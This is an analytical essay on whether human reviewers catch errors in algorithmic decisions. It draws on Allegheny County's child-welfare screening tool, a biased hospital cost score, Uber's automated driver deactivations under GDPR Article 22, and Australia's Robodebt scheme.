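The workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The British breast-screening readers, by contrast, missed more cancers when the software marked nothing.

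The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. In that 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the reports they looked into that had been scored too low, and for 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*), so it could not have swayed them directly.

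Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so screening a report out was only weak evidence that its label was false, and most of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, since even a correct score estimates only one kind of risk and does not settle what the county should do. A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a more robust method and again found that workers usually departed from wrong scores, though they showed slight automation bias where screening out needed a supervisor's approval.

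A worker who never noticed a wrong score, but ignored the scores and relied on the call and the family's records, would also make decisions that matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones. The results are therefore good evidence that workers used other information, but weaker evidence that they could tell when the tool had failed. The comparison is also somewhat noisy, because facts such as the alleged perpetrator's identity sometimes changed between the call and the recalculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have mattered less than the fault.

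### What the workers knew that the model did not

The workers had independent information, meaning facts about the case that did not come from the tool. The most important source was probably the call itself. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation as an input, so if a caller described a toddler alone in a flat overnight, the worker heard it but it had no effect on the score.

Workers could also open the county's records directly, which still held the correct number of earlier reports when the tool had wrongly counted zero. They knew how to read those records because they had done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

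The order of work also helped. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that workers gathered information, assessed the risk and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. This resembles making a judgment before seeing a tool's output, which has better support than most remedies for automation bias.

The screen showed the score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the screen had listed the inputs, since a worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" beside a thick file would have had a specific number to question. But they also think a worker might have trusted the list and never opened the file. A reviewer who checks a score only against its own faulty inputs will find that the two agree.

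Improving a model can leave a reviewer with less to add. Unlike the first version of the tool, the second, which replaced it in November 2018, took account of the allegation. This may well have improved the scores, but it also meant that the model now used part of the worker's best source of independent information.

### Thousands of overrides and an undiscovered fault

Sources disagree about how long the fault lasted. According to the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), the county told reporters that the tool sometimes showed wrong scores for more than two years. The county's research summary places the fault in the tool's first year. The longer figure seems more likely, because the first version ran for about 27 months and the corrected scores the county later sent researchers include reports up to July 2018, nearly two years after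 launch. Some doubt remains, because the county calls several points in the Associated Press article inaccurate on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

The overrides don't appear to have led anyone to the fault. Fogliato and colleagues write that the county discovered it, but they don't link the discovery to any worker's decision. The remark that workers might have detected it with a more informative screen implies that they had not.

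Researchers quoted by the Associated Press found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. It was therefore ordinary for a worker to screen in a family with a score of 12, and the decision didn't show whether the score was faulty or had been calculated correctly but missed some detail of the call. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they had two standard explanations for disagreement, that the algorithm put too much weight on history and that it lacked context. Both complaints may be true, but a worker who expects the tool to lack context has little reason to suspect a broken database query when a score looks wrong.

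Staff who suspected a problem with the tool also had little chance of getting it fixed. In the interviews that the county's summary describes, Kawakami and colleagues found that workers did not know what data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some reran it with slightly different data to work out how it behaved. Workers felt that the county discounted their feedback.

The fault was easy to find by checking the tool's inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often each input was zero when the tool ran live with how often it was zero in a later recalculation. This check is a form of design oversight and requires no opinion about any family. If the county had run it on the first month's reports, it could have found the fault in the autumn of 2016.

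A worker could also override the tool every day for a year without discovering a mistake in how the developers had tested its first version. They had divided their data so that no child appeared both in the records used to build the model and in those used to test it, but siblings could be split between the two. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that this made the published accuracy too high.

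Workers' judgement did contribute to one design change, when the county dropped the model that predicted repeat reports. The model's high scores "were resonating less strongly with screening staff" as cases worth investigating, and some of them reflected custody disputes, in which the same people call the hotline repeatedly. The developers' other reasons were that the model tended to overrepresent Black children and that a comparison with hospital injury records suggested it added nothing to the removal model. Still, staff could tell from single files that the model was predicting the wrong thing, because a score of 19 looks odd on a custody dispute.

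### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. They reported that the tool would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with a gap of 9 points for workers using the tool. The county later sent newer data and different instructions for preparing them, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

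| Repeated analysis | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The county never let the tool decide alone, and officials called the comparison hypothetical. The result also depends on the cut-off. Investigating every score of 15 or more would have reached 58% of children, while workers screened in about 47% of the Black and white children, so the two policies also differ in how many children they investigate. But even a rule that investigated only the mandatory reports would have produced a larger racial gap than the workers did, so the direction of the finding is fairly secure.

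The two analyses differed on whether the tool alone or workers using it were more accurate. In the first, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. In the second, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and workers with the tool for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. A decision counted as right if it matched the outcome the tool is meant to predict, such as later removal from home, but workers told the researchers that they were trying to judge something else.

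The table could also mean that workers carried on much as before, since the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer if children in one group are in greater danger.

Later research is more favourable to the tool. The county's summary cites an analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 46%. The county's commissioned evaluation estimated a 32% reduction, although its summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), does not mark that figure as statistically significant. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap fell by half. The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to a score reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children, perhaps because workers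 began to picture a typical low-risk family instead of a typical Black family. However, the Associated Press reported that an unpublished analysis by Allegheny's developers had found no significant effect on the gap.

If the workers did narrow the tool's gap, they did it one family at a time, without being able to see it.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing accurately

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so they use software to rank patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. It ranked patients by their predicted health care costs for the coming year, without using race as an input. The software automatically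 put forward patients in the top 3% and prompted doctors to consider enrolling the others above the 55th percentile.

The health-needs score predicted cost as a proxy for need. Cost is an appealing proxy because sick people tend to cost more and insurers record every bill. But it misleads when two groups receive different amounts of care for the same illness. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, and to $1,400 for patients who can't.

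1. Two patients have five chronic illnesses each. The one with good access receives $10,000 of care in a year and the other receives $7,000.
2. Software trained on past bills predicts exactly $10,000 and $7,000. As a forecast of cost, it is perfect.
3. The hospital offers places to everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. The first patient gets a place and the second doesn't.
4. A patient with good access passes the cut-off with five illnesses. A patient with poor access needs seven.

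In general, if a group receives $k$ dollars of care per unit of need $h$, a perfect prediction of cost gives a score of $S = kh$. At any given score, the need is

$$h = \frac{S}{k}.$$

Patients in the group that receives less care are therefore sicker than others with the same score, in this example by a factor of 2,000/1,400, or 1.43. Improving the cost forecast doesn't help, because it already has no error.

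In the hospital's data, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software passed the test its makers had set. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The researchers attributed this to unequal access to care, which leads to less spending on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

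According to *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the share of extra-help places that go to Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got the higher figure from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. A real score would predict illness imperfectly, so it would move fewer places. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic illnesses.

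### Why the doctors corrected so little

Doctors could depart from the ranking, so the researchers checked whether they had made up for its racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had instead chosen those among them with the most predicted illnesses, the share would have been 26.9%. Departures from the ranking therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between those two figures (0.9 of 8.6 points), and even this small difference could be chance. Enrolment also depended on factors other than doctors' decisions, such as a patient's insurance and where they lived.

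This seems puzzling at first, because the doctors had plenty of independent information from knowing their patients and being able to read the notes. Such information made overrides useful in Allegheny and among the best bail judges.

A call worker who hears that a toddler is alone in a flat overnight knows that a low score of 3 is no reason to stay away, because the allegation contradicts the recommendation. A doctor who sees a patient with five chronic illnesses and a health-needs score at the 90th percentile notices no contradiction, because a high score is what the doctor would expect for someone that ill. To object, the doctor would have to know that white patients with the same score were, on average, less ill, which the patient's own file doesn't show.

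An individual doctor would struggle to discover it. Suppose the number of illnesses among patients with similar scores has a standard deviation of 3. Detecting an average difference of one illness between Black and white patients, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, would take about 140 patients from each group with similar scores. A doctor with 2,000 patients might have 60 in the top 3% of scores, perhaps seven of them Black. The hospital, however, had enough data to check at any time by comparing the scores with some measure of health other than cost.

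Correcting individual cases is even harder when places are limited. The decision to investigate a neglect report depends mostly on one family's circumstances, although the county's budget limits how many families it can visit. A place in a care programme should go to whoever needs it most, but a doctor who sees only their own patients can't rank them against everyone else's. Errors affecting patients below the 55th percentile were harder still for doctors to correct, because they weren't prompted to consider those patients.

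Independent information therefore helps a reviewer catch an error only if it conflicts with the output in a way the reviewer can recognise from the individual case. The zero inputs in Allegheny often created such a conflict, as did the custody disputes with high scores. The cost target almost never did, because every file contained a reasonable prediction of a reasonable-looking quantity.

Allegheny's tool may also have a hidden proxy. It predicts removal from home, which child-protection agencies and courts decide, so it may be predicting the authorities' behaviour as well as danger to the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues called this concern valid and tested it using hospital records, which the child-protection system does not control. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, but the link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for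 others (1.89).

The researchers also looked at cancer as a check, because a score for neglect should not predict it. Across all children the link was weak and uncertain, but among non-Black children, those in the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of cancer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). This suggests that the score may partly reflect how much contact a child has with hospitals or public services, although the researchers made several comparisons and this result could be due to chance.

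A call worker would have trouble spotting such a problem because the evidence is missing from the file. The tool's information about drug treatment and mental illness comes from public records, and families who pay privately for care leave fewer of them. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that the people in the county's data would get higher scores than middle-class white families who have less contact with public systems. Even if a worker discounts the score of a poor family with a long record, they can't add the records missing from a rich family's file.

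### What became of the two tools

Allegheny still uses its tool, which the county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes as a support for professional judgement. The 2020 findings apply to an older version, and the conditions for overriding the tool have changed. Since the second version, staff see a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number for the reports the tool rates most serious, and the software selects investigation by default. When the county introduced the label, a supervisor who disagreed had to give written reasons.

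The software also defaults to no investigation for some low scores. In 2019 this applied only if every child in the report was at least 12 and the score was below 11, which covered about 4% of reports. By 2024 it applied to scores up to 12 and children aged 7 or older. The county says supervisors still regularly override both defaults. But a falsely low score now comes with a recommendation not to investigate, whereas in 2016 the software showed only the score.

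The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* objects to another choice that has survived the redesigns, judging a household by its highest-scoring child. If each child independently had a 15% chance of a score in the top band, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of the label and a family with three would have a 39% chance. Siblings' scores are surely related, so the real difference is smaller, but larger families still face higher odds, and reviewers could not see this from any single file.

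By 2022, at least 11 US states had used algorithmic tools in child welfare, according to the ACLU, and Illinois had dropped one. The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that federal civil rights lawyers were considering how Allegheny County's tool might affect people with disabilities. The county has usually answered critics by saying that staff can always override the score. Green argues that governments should not rely on this assurance.

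Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the health score's manufacturer on a version with a different target, a combination of cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and in tests on national data the new version reduced that gap by 84%. In October 2019 New York State regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory.

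In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that bars federally funded health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The cost score had no input for race, so a hospital that searched only for such inputs could have missed it.

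## Uber's drivers and the legal test for real human review

When a company lets software dismiss people and has an employee approve the result, a court may have to decide whether the employee actually reviewed the decision. The best-known European dispute over this began when Uber accused four drivers in Britain and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers sued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

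Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, software alone must have made it, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree, as when a lender's website refuses a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the outcome.

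Under 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

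### Two reviewers in Krakow

Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The training company VinciWorks gives a typical example, in which a driver is suspected of taking needless detours to raise fares. Uber said a specialist team in Krakow, Poland, then investigated each case the software flagged. Its protocols called for staff to consider facts beyond the software's information, and two staff members had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account.

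In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's reviews as meaningful human involvement, as the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that the decisions about three of the four drivers were therefore solely automated.

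Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers. The labour-data group WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him first, which made real human involvement plausible.

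The court ruled that Uber had given too little evidence of a real review, but it did not find that the Krakow team approved every flag. Figures on how often the team rejected flags would have helped, but they would not have settled whether the review was real. The more discerning loan officer in the earlier example reverses 277 of 10,000 decisions, or 2.8%. A rate near zero could come from a reviewer who approves everything or from a careful reviewer of software that is almost always right. A better test would have been to mix 100 cases with known innocent explanations into the team's queue and count how many it cleared.

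### What the drivers were allowed to learn

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors the system had considered and how much weight each carried overall. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, reports that the court found a complete refusal disproportionate, given the harm that unexplained dismissals do to workers.

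Six months later the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. The union said Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but none about the automated part. Uber eventually apologised to one driver and admitted a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court*, which drew on Guardian reporting.

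The interviewed driver did not get this explanation. The Court of Appeal read the GDPR's right to information about a system's logic as applying only when a decision is solely automated, so a company that adds a real reviewer no longer owes that information. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and he prefers the broader approach of Austria's data protection authority. The criticism seems right. A conversation with a driver may expose a mistaken accusation, but it doesn't show whether one of the dozens of rules is faulty. Under the court's reading, a company can withhold the facts outsiders need to oversee the system's design because a person reviews its outputs.

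### The 825 million euro fine

Drivers in France had meanwhile complained about a different part of Uber's system, and in 2020 a French human rights group took the complaints of more than 170 of them to the French privacy regulator, the CNIL. The case passed to the Dutch Data Protection Authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling (2026) calls this the second-largest GDPR fine yet.

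The authority applied the three conditions of Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. The decisions were solely automated because of what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) calls "the complete absence of human intervention". They affected drivers significantly because blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, a breach of Article 13.

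According to the EDPB's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a decision. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the Dutch authority has not said how many drivers were affected or how much of the fine is for each breach.

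The two Uber cases also differ in timing. The Court of Appeal considered the final closure of accounts, where Uber could at least cite the involvement of two employees. The fine also covers temporary blocks, which stopped a driver's income before anyone had looked at the case. If a careful review restored the account a week later, the driver would still have lost a week of work.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Human review would probably help more with suspected fraud than with low ratings. A driver accused of a needless detour can explain that the police had closed a road, which is the kind of independent information that made overrides useful in Allegheny County. If the cut-off were 4.5 stars and a driver had 4.4, a reviewer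 could read the complaints and check the arithmetic, but could not tell from one account whether passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents.

A Dutch government-backed body that hears complaints about multinational companies considered Uber's deactivations in 2025. According to the OECD, it concluded that the deactivations fell short of the OECD's international guidelines on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias.

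Some of Uber's decisions are too numerous to review one by one. In a companion ruling in 2023, the Court of Appeal treated Uber's automated pricing as a series of decisions that together affect drivers considerably. The foundation WIE International is now suing Uber over automated pay and the allocation of rides. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a preliminary estimate by economists the foundation hired that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show why pricing needs design oversight, since nobody can approve each fare while a passenger waits and a fare that is slightly too low looks ordinary.

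### When a score counts as the decision

Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts, but in lending one company often calculates a score and another decides what to do with it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, for example to grant or refuse a loan.

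The German court that referred the case had said banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. If Article 22 had applied only to the bank, an applicant could have received no explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to disclose it. The ruling places the duty on SCHUFA, which chose the data and the formula and can change them.

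The Amsterdam court asked what Uber's reviewers did. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, the test is instead how much the outcome depends on the score, so a human signature at the bank does not remove the credit bureau's duties. But the ruling doesn't set a percentage, and agreement between scores and decisions is imperfect evidence of reliance. A bank that refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores might have refused most of them anyway for low income. Measuring reliance would require comparing decisions made with and without the score for similar applicants.

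The law on explanations has also changed since the Uber ruling. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put that claim to a court or regulator rather than simply refuse to explain. The law on automation may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new text would state that they may do so even where a human could have decided instead.

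### How long a review takes

Time per case is a simple check on whether a review could have been real. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 156 people working full-time for two months.

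Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that its doctors had signed off rejections in batches without opening the files. Cigna disputes this, saying that the software speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests and that the checks take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the suit to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened, so the judge did not find that the reviews were a sham.

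If the 1.2-second figure is right, nobody could have read a medical record in that time. The rejections could still have been correct, because a list of accepted diagnoses may be right for most simple tests. But then any protection for patients would have come from the quality of the list, and checking the list is design oversight. Longer reviews can also fail, since the doctors in the automation bias experiments had minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice.

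### Which duties the EU's AI Act puts where

Article 22 can apply to any software, including a set of hand-written rules. The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems, and its strictest duties apply only to high-risk ones, which include many systems for hiring, managing and dismissing workers. Most of these duties concern how the system is designed.

| Duty in the AI Act | What it requires | Kind of oversight |
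|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable risks and keeps reviewing them throughout the system's life | Design |
| Article 10, data | The provider examines training and test data for gaps and likely biases | Design |
| Article 14, human oversight | A person can disregard, override or reverse an output | Output |
| Article 72, monitoring after launch | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use | Design |

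Article 14 is less focused on single outputs than the table suggests. The text (European Commission, *Article 14*) also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected performance and halt the system with a stop button, which affects every later output. The developer must build the system to make this possible. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities.

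The article requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. Under the article, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The recruiters and lenders in the European Commission's experiment knew that the AI might lead them to discriminate, and its bias toward men still affected their choices.

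Legislators postponed these duties in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Uber drivers in the EU don't have to rely on Article 22 alone in the meantime, because Directive 2024/2831 on platform work requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

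California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, limits how far employers can rely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. Broader rules on automated decisions from the state's privacy regulator take effect on 1 January 2027. Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

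### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that laws of this kind rely on the wrong safeguard. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and material on the Allegheny tool. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, and he ranks this as the least demanding of three approaches. Another approach stresses the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and the third requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

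He finds two flaws in the policies. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring human review gives false reassurance, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

Much of the evidence on accuracy supports the first claim. Most of the bail judges did worse than the software they were checking, as did the dermatology doctors on average. But "cannot reliably" is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny's call workers investigated many of the families whose scores were falsely low, and Jobindex's recruiters produced fairer lists than the software did. Reviewers in both places had information or options that the software lacked. Whether review works therefore has to be tested for each system.

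The second claim is harder to test because it concerns what agencies and companies would have done without the reassurance. Uber's case gives it some support. Uber's defence relied heavily on the two Krakow employees, and the first court ruled in its favour because of them. But the Court of Appeal did not accept their involvement as proof of real review, so a requirement for human review need not become a loophole if judges demand evidence. Getting that ruling took the drivers two more years of litigation after their first defeat. They had the support of a union and specialist lawyers, which most people who lose an income don't have.

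Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, without abolishing human review or banning algorithms. First, a government agency must explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency must publish this justification and get public review and approval before using the algorithm.

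The first stage would have been useful in these cases. It would have required the Krakow team to provide a measured success rate, and a hospital to explain why predicted cost was a fair measure of need. Approval before launch is less useful against faults that appear later, such as the database fault in Allegheny, so it needs to be combined with monitoring. A written justification can also become as much of a formality as a reviewer's signature. The plan is also meant for governments, which answer to voters, so Uber would need a regulator in the voters' place.

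### What a hearing adds

Individual review also serves a purpose that accuracy figures don't measure. Someone accused of fraud has an interest in learning the accusation, answering it and getting the account back if the answer is good. Article 22 therefore pairs human intervention with the rights to express a view and contest the decision. Green accepts part of this, writing that justice for individuals requires human judgment where decisions depend on ethics and context.

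Better design can't replace a hearing, because no design removes every error. Suppose software wrongly flags 2% of 50,000 honest drivers, or 1,000 people, and a redesign halves the rate. The redesign spares 500 drivers, more than most appeal teams could help, but the other 500 still need someone with the power to restore their accounts. A hearing works better than rereading the file without consulting the driver, because the driver can supply facts the software never had.

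A hearing on one driver's case is a poor way to discover a pattern, just as no single match reveals the error rates at issue in the *Bridges* case on British police facial recognition. To find a pattern, someone has to collect many cases. In France, 171 drivers complained to the same human rights group, and the investigation that followed examined how Uber's system treated drivers in general.

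## Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied to every case

An Australian tribunal repeatedly ruled against the same fault in a government debt system known as Robodebt, but the government kept the system running. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

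Robodebt's core was a division that a clerk could do by hand, and it used no machine learning. It is still relevant to AI oversight because the software applied one wrong rule to everyone, and because conditions were unusually good for correcting that rule through individual cases. A person could see the fault in a single file, and tribunal members had the legal power to set a debt aside.

### How averaging created a debt

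Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on their income in each fortnight. The tax office held only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

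1. The worker correctly reports no income while on benefits and receives 13 payments of A$500.
2. The employer reports wages of A$26,000 for the year to the tax office.
3. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and records A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work.
4. Someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$50, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all.
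5. The department adds a 10% penalty and demands A$6,435.

The worker owes nothing. A second worker who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid that income while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights, would owe A$5,850. Both have the same yearly total, so no software could use that figure to tell them apart.

Averaging also tends to err against the recipient, because it moves income from fortnights with work to fortnights without, which is when people claim benefits. It understates the worker's income by A$1,000 in the 13 paid fortnights, but the worker claimed nothing then, so the understatement does not reduce the debt.

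The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had stable fortnightly incomes, according to Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard many of the appeals (*Australian Social Services Scandals*, 2026). Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, an expert witness to the later public inquiry explained on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy. A student who finished a degree in November and began full-time work in January would appear to have earned wages while still studying.

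### Fewer staff checks and a reversed burden of proof

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. In the older procedure, described in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Holmes, 2023), staff picked about 20,000 files each year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific payment information. For the warehouse worker, the employer's records would have shown 13 fortnights without wages.

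Under Robodebt, the department treated the discrepancy itself as evidence of a debt. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. Recipients had to go online and disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters, and many letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

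Answering the letter was risky too. The warehouse worker could log on, see A$26,000 for the year and confirm it because it was correct, and the software would then average that figure. In his slides for community lawyers, Carney (2020) cites case law that puts the practical burden of proving a debt on the agency rather than the recipient.

Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure when a recipient didn't respond. The older reviews had protected people because officers gathered new facts.

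### The tribunal's decisions

A recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a member reviewed the case afresh, unlike in the 1.2-second checks alleged at Cigna. In March 2017 Carney, then a member, asked the department to answer specific questions of law about averaging. The department did not attend the hearing, and its written submissions skipped two of the questions. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and was therefore unlawful as a method. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment, though the Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that anyone had meant to prevent scrutiny.

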